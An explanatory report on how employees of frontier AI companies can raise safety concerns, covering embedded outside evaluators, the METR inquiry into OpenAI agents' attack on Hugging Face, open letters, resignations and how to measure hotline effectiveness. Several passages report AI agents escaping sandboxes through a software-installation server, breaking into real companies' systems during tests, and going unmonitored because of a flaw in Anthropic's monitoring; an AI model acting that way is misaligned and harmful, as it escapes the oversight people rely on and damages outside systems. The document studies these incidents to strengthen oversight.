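In the first such exercise, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report on the weaknesses and let some METR staff see a redacted version (METR, 2026). According to Charnock and colleagues, one flaw had left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR found it. By comparison, OpenAI's reporting policy allows two business days to acknowledge a misconduct report.

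Evaluators who work among employees may also hear concerns that nobody has raised with management. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators can't see.

Evaluators could also help keep the engineer anonymous. An evaluator who regularly tests sandboxes could try the connection and report it as their own finding. However, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had yet examined sandboxes and agents' permissions.

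They propose three levels of escalation:

1. A senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, receives the findings and is formally accountable for the company's response.
2. Serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator sends a largely unredacted report to a government body.

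Charnock and colleagues recommend adopting the first two levels now and adding the third as the practice matures, because companies might refuse to host evaluators who could report them to the government. They leave open how serious a concern must be to move up a level. Evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information from it, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

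This proposal does not let an evaluator stop a test. An evaluator still at work at eight in the evening could look at the engineer's configuration and phone the responsible executive.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

The inquiry into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had much narrower terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore had no mandate to ask what happened to the emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring.

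Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned on two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the third visit they received a broader set of 1,196, some of which they had already seen. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

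The investigators asked to speak to researchers working on the incident, interviewed nine of them in some depth, and found them forthcoming. But these interviews are different from a reporting channel open to any employee with something to report.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts.

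METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission shows the weakness of a voluntary arrangement, in which an evaluator needs the company's goodwill to be invited again. An employee who tells such an evaluator about a problem can't be sure that the public will hear of it. The company may still learn something, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledged that the inquiry had informed its own analysis.

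### What the companies have agreed since

Dario Amodei later committed Anthropic to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, desks and company laptops. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, KJZZ reported.

Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR to investigate four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The agreement lasts eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms are much better for an employee with a concern than those of the OpenAI inquiry, because conversations with METR can go beyond the original incidents.

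In July, Anthropic reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR in August, it noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

At OpenAI, Balesni feared that the company would use the October dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. There is little sign of that so far. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors in November.

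Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, can't freely publish what employees tell it. A tip about something it can check, such as an open connection, is therefore more useful to it than an employee's opinion that managers are careless.

### Asking an expert without giving the details

An employee at a company with no embedded evaluators can still get advice through AIWI's Third Opinion service. Insiders can anonymously ask jointly selected independent experts questions on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information.

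The engineer could ask whether a capable agent might escape from a sandbox through a server that installs software for it. An expert could answer yes from public reports, because OpenAI's agents escaped in roughly that way in July. But the engineer needs to know whether an agent could escape through this server. Suppose three-quarters of the sandboxes matching the engineer's description have a second barrier that blocks the connection. Without seeing the configuration, the expert can only put the chance of a real hole at 25%. Each detail the engineer adds would improve the answer, but might breach the confidentiality agreement or reveal which company is involved.

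Asking an expert what to check would be more useful. The expert might suggest finding out whether the server can reach any address or only those on an approved list, and the engineer could do that in minutes without sharing the result. An outside opinion is less useful for persuading the manager, who will ask who gave it and what the engineer told the expert. Finding a suitable expert also takes time, so the service probably suits a long-running doubt about a testing method better than a problem with tomorrow's test.

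### The July 2026 letter on pacing

Employees can also warn the public together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter about the speed of AI development. They argued that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

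A later count put the signatures at 1,386, but there is no reliable figure for the share of staff who signed. Google and Meta together employ hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom don't build frontier models, so a percentage of all employees would mean little.

Signing an open letter is less risky when more people sign. Suppose a company picks three signers at random to punish as a warning to others. If ten employees sign, each has a 30% chance of being chosen, and someone with $2 million of equity at stake has an expected loss of $600,000. If 300 sign, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss to $20,000. However, companies are unlikely to choose at random, so the organisers and the first people to sign bear more of the risk. One remedy is to keep the names secret until enough people have signed. Executives also signed the July letter, which made it harder for companies to treat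 a signature as disloyalty.

A letter with many signatures also shows employees how many colleagues share their worry. Milliken and colleagues found that people who keep quiet often know coworkers who are doing the same, and a letter can give them the confidence to speak up. But more than 1,000 people at rival companies can agree only on general requests. The July letter asked for government action and could not have included a request as specific as closing a connection in a sandbox.

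### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and thought both were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He also urged other employees to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

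Axios reported that the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Lawmakers soon noticed it. Altman made his promise about evaluators four days after the post, but the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under pressure, so it is impossible to tell how much Coxon contributed.

Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared it would have to "cut corners" later if the race continued, and thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. His resignation is good evidence that some insiders take the danger seriously, especially since he left before his Anthropic equity vested. But he did not allege a specific failure that an investigator could check or a manager could fix.

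By leaving, Coxon gave up his access to Anthropic's systems and internal discussions. He left about a month before the company agreed to let METR's staff in and allowed employees to discuss confidential matters with them. After only four months, he probably had little influence to lose. Robinson gave up much more when he resigned from OpenAI.

Some employees can raise similar concerns without resigning. Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making AI systems follow human values, echoed Coxon's concerns and admitted that the company had no clear solution, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). That account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence of the lead's exact words. Public attention to a resignation may make it easier for remaining staff to speak, since managers won't want another resignation.

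### The engineer who warned about Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineer at Microsoft, kept his job while he complained. He had found that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, could produce disturbing pictures. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose model the product used. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

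According to *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025), Jones reported that the product generated graphic and violent content alongside images of children. He repeatedly asked for warnings and restrictions, but Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. CNBC reported that within days of his letters, Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts he had complained about. This was a small change compared with what he wanted, but it responded directly to his warning.

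His concern was unusually easy to raise outside the company. Anyone with the product could enter the same prompts and see the results, so he didn't need to reveal secrets. The FTC also already had authority over misleading claims to consumers. The engineer's warning is just as specific, but an outsider can't check the sandbox without the company's permission.

### Leaks and missing context

Companies object that contact with outsiders risks leaks, and evaluators are indeed targets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Courts can also demand evaluators' documents, as Charnock and colleagues point out. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

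These are good reasons to forbid employees from sending confidential files to a researcher's personal phone, but weaker reasons to keep out an evaluator who works in the company's offices on a company laptop. If the evaluator must also wait before joining a competitor, they may be less likely to take secrets there than an employee who can move next month.

The other objection is that outsiders lack context and that employees who go to them bypass the people who have it. The Hugging Face inquiry partly supports this, since the investigators misunderstood a recurring term in the agents' messages until their third visit. But people with context also make mistakes. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by its models. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and biased in their reasoning.

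Evaluators also get much of their context from employees, so a company that discourages employees from talking to them leaves them less informed. It could instead ask employees who raise a concern with an evaluator to tell a manager too, unless the concern is about that manager. The engineer has already told the manager, who plans to run the test anyway.

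## Measuring whether a reporting channel works

Suppose the directors of the engineer's company ask for the year's hotline figures. The figures won't include the engineer's warning, because the engineer sent it to the manager in a chat message. If the figures include no reports about containment, the directors can't tell whether the sandboxes are secure or employees have stopped mentioning the flaws.

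Companies have cited a lack of reports in their defence. When 21st Century Fox was accused of ignoring a television host's misconduct, it replied that no employee had reported any on its anonymous hotline. People familiar with the company said there had been no discussion of it having a hotline, as Soltes (2018) recounts in *The Difficulty of Being Good*. Some executives aim for zero reports, according to NAVEX, which sells hotline systems and supplies Anthropic's, but a company can easily reach zero by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

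### Reading the usual measures

A low number of hotline reports could mean that employees noticed few problems or that they reported only a small share of those they noticed, and the hotline's records alone can't show which. Other measures can help distinguish these causes, but each is also ambiguous. The typical values below come from NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark* (2026), which covers 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees.

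| Measure | Typical value in 2025 | Why it is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | A low figure can mean few problems or little trust |
| Share of reports that are anonymous | 55% | A high figure can mean fear, or a web form that makes anonymity easy |
| Share substantiated | 44% | A high figure can mean careful investigators, or employees who wait until they have proof |
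| Time to close a case | 28 days | A short time can mean efficient work or hasty dismissal |
| Share of retaliation complaints substantiated | 16% | A low figure can mean weak complaints, or retaliation that is hard to prove |

These figures also depend on how organisations count, since those that record concerns from every source report higher volumes than those that track only some channels. The median was 1.86 reports per 100 employees in North America and 0.77 in Europe, so an AI company that moved staff from San Francisco to London might see fewer reports without any change in trust.

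Two other measures better reflect what employees think. The first is whether people who have reported once would do so again. Actual second reports are harder to interpret, because someone may report again because they trust the channel or because nobody fixed the problem. The second is an anonymous staff survey that asks whether people noticed a serious problem in the past year and what they did about it. A survey can reach people who never used the channel, although those who trust the company least may not answer.

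Some standard measures work poorly for safety concerns. The share of reports substantiated can mislead because investigators often can't substantiate a concern that is really a disagreement about risk. Average response time can also mislead, since a 28-day average doesn't help an engineer who needs an answer within thirteen hours. It would be more useful to count how often someone with the right expertise gave a reasoned answer before the test or launch took place.

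### Stubben and Welch's study

The best-known evidence on how to interpret report numbers comes from professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. NAVEX gave them records of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies from 2004 to 2017, according to *The Value & Storytelling of Compliance Data* (Welch and Penman, 2021). The records omitted names and the text of the reports. Most of NAVEX's categories, such as harassment, accounting problems and theft, are unrelated to product safety.

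Stubben and Welch used three measures of how actively each company used its reporting system, including the number of reports, and compared them with later lawsuits and settlements. They summarized an early version of the study, covering more than 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). The summary gives the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in use. If use followed a bell curve, that increase would move an average company above about 84% of the others.

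| Period | Pending material lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Following year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Following three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

For a company that would otherwise have 100 lawsuits over three years, the difference is about seven fewer lawsuits. Total settlement payouts fell by a larger percentage than the number of lawsuits, which implies that companies paid roughly 15% less per lawsuit. That fits Stubben and Welch's explanation that managers used the reports to deal with problems while they were still small. They also found no sign that companies with more internal reports had more reports to regulators.

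Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of a bad company. If report numbers mainly reflected how much was going wrong, those companies should have had more lawsuits. Edmondson's hospital research found a similar pattern, with better-led units recording more errors.

It is much less certain that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies that used their systems more were also older and more profitable, while those with weaker governance or more signs of manipulated earnings used them less. A competent management team could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, even if the reports changed nothing. Statistical controls can account only for differences that researchers have measured. A company expecting a lawsuit might also discourage written complaints, in which case the legal trouble would be causing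 the low reporting.

Stubben and Welch had to compare companies as they were, so an experiment would be more convincing. A large company could randomly choose some offices to promote the channel this year and the rest to do so next year, then compare what happened to problems in the two groups.

NAVEX Global, which supplied the data, has made stronger claims. Its *Hotlines & Headlines* (2019) describes a follow-up analysis in which the fifth of companies with the fewest reports paid an average of $10.7 million in regulatory fines, while those in the second-highest fifth paid less than $5 million. NAVEX calls such differences savings, but a comparison between companies doesn't show what one company would save by getting more reports. The total cost of fines kept falling as reports increased, but the number of fines did not keep falling. NAVEX suggests that regulators may reduce fines for companies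 with good reporting systems. If so, part of the apparent benefit comes from regulators' leniency rather than from fewer violations.

Welch and Stubben (2020) also found that second-hand reports were, on average, more credible and more useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines than first-hand ones. First-hand reports are often minor personal complaints, such as a broken thermostat, while second-hand reports often concern suspicions about someone else. Reports with few details were also unusually useful, because some people send a short message to see who answers before they say more. A company that discards vague safety reports may therefore lose some of its most useful ones.

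### Evidence that points the other way

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made listed companies set up anonymous channels for complaints about accounting. The share of frauds that whistleblowers detected then fell from 21% to 16%, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research study cited by the management magazine strategy+business. These figures only compare the periods before and after the Act, so something else may have caused the fall. Auditors may have caught more frauds, or companies may have dealt with more of them before anyone outside found out. Still, the fall is a reason not to assume that a new channel will automatically bring more problems to light.

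Part of the reason may be that directors commit less money to investigating anonymous complaints. In an experiment described by strategy+business, directors who read an anonymous complaint about possible accounting fraud would have spent an average of about $24,000 investigating it, compared with about $40,000 for directors who read a complaint with a name attached. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) reports a similar pattern, which was strongest when the allegations threatened the directors' own reputations.

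Stubben and Welch can also be right, since they measured how much people used a channel, not whether one existed. A company can install a hotline and still handle its reports badly.

### A worked example

Two hypothetical AI companies, Alder and Birch, have 4,000 employees each. In one year, Alder's employees file 60 reports (1.5 per 100 employees) and Birch's file six (0.15 per 100). At NAVEX's median rate, a company of this size would have 66 reports. Alder's total therefore looks ordinary, while Birch's suggests either that the company has very few safety problems or that its employees rarely report them.

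Hotline figures alone don't show how willing employees are to report problems, because they leave out the problems employees noticed but didn't report. Suppose a survey finds that employees at one company, Alder, noticed 100 serious problems and reported 60 of them, while employees at another, Birch, reported six. If Birch's employees noticed only ten, they were as willing to speak up as Alder's and had less to report, but if they noticed 100, then 94 serious problems went unreported.

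Alternatively, Birch's employees may raise plenty of concerns but rarely need the hotline. The invented figures below show how further data could support opposite conclusions about the two companies.

| Further data | If Birch's employees keep quiet | If Birch settles most concerns elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who noticed a serious problem and told someone able to act | Alder 75%, Birch 10% | Alder 35%, Birch 85% |
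| Safety concerns resolved in team chats | Alder 150, Birch 5 | Alder 20, Birch 200 |
| Anonymous hotline reports | Alder 24 of 60, Birch 6 of 6 | Alder 54 of 60, Birch 2 of 6 |
| Typical wait for an expert's answer | Alder 1 day, Birch 40 days | Alder 40 days, Birch 1 day |
| Named reporters who left within a year | Alder 2 of 36, Birch has none to follow | Alder 3 of 6, Birch 0 of 4 |
| Reporters who would use the hotline again | Alder 45 of 60, Birch 1 of 6 | Alder 15 of 60, Birch 5 of 6 |

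The share of employees who leave after reporting a concern is probably a better measure of retaliation than the number of retaliation complaints, because people who fear retaliation may also be afraid to complain about it. That share should be compared with the departure rate among similar colleagues who didn't report one, since many AI researchers change jobs anyway.

Birch's figures are also too small to support many conclusions on their own. If it averages six reports a year, chance alone will produce between two and eleven reports in about 96% of years. A rise from six to ten after a training campaign would therefore be weak evidence that the training worked. One extra substantiated case would raise the substantiation rate from 50% to 67%.

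In an example from Welch and Penman, one business unit had 0.5 reports per 100 employees and the corporate centre had 6.1. Similarly, all 60 of Alder's reports could come from sales and customer support, with none from the people who test dangerous agents. But if that testing team has 40 members and reports at Alder's average rate, it would average only 0.6 reports a year and make none in more than half of years. A year without reports is therefore weak evidence of a problem in a team that small, so the company has to ask its members directly.

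Welch and Penman found that calling a reporting channel a "help line" increased the number of reports and reduced the share that investigators substantiated. The lower share may mean that employees have started asking about problems before they are sure, though a manager judged on the substantiation rate might regard it as a failure.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

Outsiders lack usage data, so they have mostly graded companies' policies. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria in five groups.

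| Group and number of criteria | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them (8) | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 6 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigations (5) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Governance and quality checks (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

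The Chinese company Alibaba scored 0.5, and its rivals DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

The order of the top three means very little. The overall score gives each group of criteria about the same weight, so each AI safety criterion counts twice as much as each criterion about channels. If all 29 criteria counted equally, OpenAI would lead with 5.2, followed by Google with 5.1 and Anthropic with 5.0.

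The companies scored best on written promises and worst on ways to find out whether they keep those promises. No company scored anything for measuring how well its system works, for independent certification, for training or for a right to appeal. None got credit for watching for retaliation for at least a year after an investigation.

The scores also combine published text with companies' survey answers about themselves. Anthropic had no public policy at the time but scored 10 for the range of people it protected, after describing them in the survey. Google told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days but scored zero on that criterion, so the scorers evidently didn't accept every unpublished promise. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress, though the institute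 had given Google 2 out of 10 for making the policy accessible.

A separate evaluation of the whistleblowing systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands ranked Google among the worst three, according to AIWI. The two results may reflect different criteria or different parts of Google, but their disagreement is a good reason not to rely on either alone.

The November scores are now out of date, because Anthropic published a policy in December and OpenAI expanded its own in January 2026. Full marks for OpenAI's new deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving updates would raise its overall score from 4.8 to 5.6. Those deadlines might not help the engineer, since OpenAI has promised them only for misconduct reports.

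The Future of Life Institute published a newer edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. These grades also cover company structure, so Google's lower position doesn't show that its reporting channel got worse. The index covers a company's reporting culture and record separately from the quality of its policy.

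### Scoring speak-up culture from safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, including speak-up culture, using only their published safety frameworks. On that criterion, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 25%, and the others, including Google DeepMind and Meta, 10% or less.

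These results differ sharply from the Future of Life Institute's. xAI scored well because it promises in its framework to protect employees who report breaches or warn government agencies about imminent threats. OpenAI scored badly because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but doesn't include a promise not to retaliate, although the separate policy does. OpenAI could raise its score by copying that promise into its framework, without making its employees any safer.

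According to the study, documents may not reflect practice, and its scores measure whether commitments exist, not how good they are. A score for "speak-up culture" is therefore based on a few paragraphs of company text. It can help an employee find out what a company has promised and help a regulator see which promises are missing, but it can't show whether an engineer's manager would listen to a concern.

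### What companies disclose about use

AIWI rates companies on how much they reveal about their whistleblowing systems, separately from how good those systems are. A company reaches Level 1 by publishing its whistleblowing policy. It reaches Level 2 by publishing evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports and their outcomes, retaliation complaints, the share of reporters who later left, appeal rates, and surveys of employees' awareness and trust.

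AIWI found no frontier AI company at Level 2. Publishing such figures is common elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about whistleblowing cases, usually in their annual reports.

Anthropic has come closest. According to AIWI, it informally gave METR information about the use of its reporting system during a review of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI didn't include the figures, but said that publishing usage and outcome reports would make Anthropic the first AI company to reach Level 2.

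A company might reasonably worry that publishing small numbers would identify people. If Birch announced one substantiated containment report, the team might guess who sent it. Birch could instead publish two-year totals or combine categories, and give the details to its directors and an outside reviewer. It should also publish the number of employees covered and the reporting routes it counted, or readers won't be able to compare its figures with other companies'.

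A published figure can also create bad incentives. If executives promise to reduce the average time taken to close a case, investigators can close difficult cases early. If they promise more reports, managers can ask staff to put trivial questions through the hotline. Several measures together are harder to manipulate, especially if they include a survey run by someone outside the company.

### Trial reports

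Testing a hotline can reveal faults that reading a company's policies would not. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School sent nearly 250 companies four inquiries about possible misconduct, involving manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a bouncing email address or a link to the wrong page.

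More than 90% of the companies replied in good time, so Soltes rejected the claim that companies routinely ignore reports. But companies he expected to have weak financial controls were more likely to answer the bribery inquiry by saying it was acceptable to go ahead, without asking for more information. A test should therefore check the quality of the answer as well as its speed.

An AI company's board could arrange a similar exercise in which a tester sends a realistic report about an open sandbox connection at eight in the evening. The tester would record when someone read it, when it reached a person who understood sandboxes, and whether that person could delay the sandbox test. Someone senior would need to know about the exercise so that it didn't disrupt real work. Staff might feel tricked if they didn't know such exercises happen, so the company should tell them without saying when.

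One successful test of a reporting channel proves little. If a channel fails one time in five, four tests will all succeed about 41% of the time, and it takes 14 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Tests also can't measure whether employees are afraid to use the channel, because the tester's career isn't at risk.

### Audits, exit interviews and past warnings

An independent auditor could take a random sample of closed cases, check whether the company fixed the problem in each, and compare the reporters' later pay, reviews and departures with those of similar colleagues. Soltes notes that checking whether a hotline works falls outside the traditional work of financial auditors, so a company would have to ask for this specifically. The auditor would need technical help with safety cases, since a case file can look complete even if the expert it relied on was wrong.

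In exit interviews, a company could ask departing employees what they had worried about, whether they told anyone, and what they expected to happen if they did. They will probably speak more freely to an outsider, and more freely once the company has settled their severance and equity. People who leave are likely to be unhappier than those who stay, so their answers are more useful for finding specific failures than for estimating how common those failures are.

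A company can also start from an incident and search for earlier warnings. When ADT, an American home-security company, investigated an employee theft scheme, it found that its hotline had received more than seven calls about the scheme, going back two years. The scheme cost ADT over $100,000, and the company's forensic audit manager estimated that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. Nobody had investigated the calls adequately, and a trial call to check that the phone worked would not have revealed this.

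OpenAI could do the same for the Hugging Face attack by tracing the two employees' emails about poor monitoring, starting with the executives who received them and ending with the decisions that followed.

Hindsight makes such reviews too harsh. After an escape, the warning that predicted it looks obvious, while dozens of similar warnings that came to nothing are easy to forget. Reviewers should also look at how the company handled a sample of those other warnings, and judge each decision by what people knew at the time. They should search chats and emails as well as the hotline's records, or they would miss warnings such as an engineer's message to a manager.
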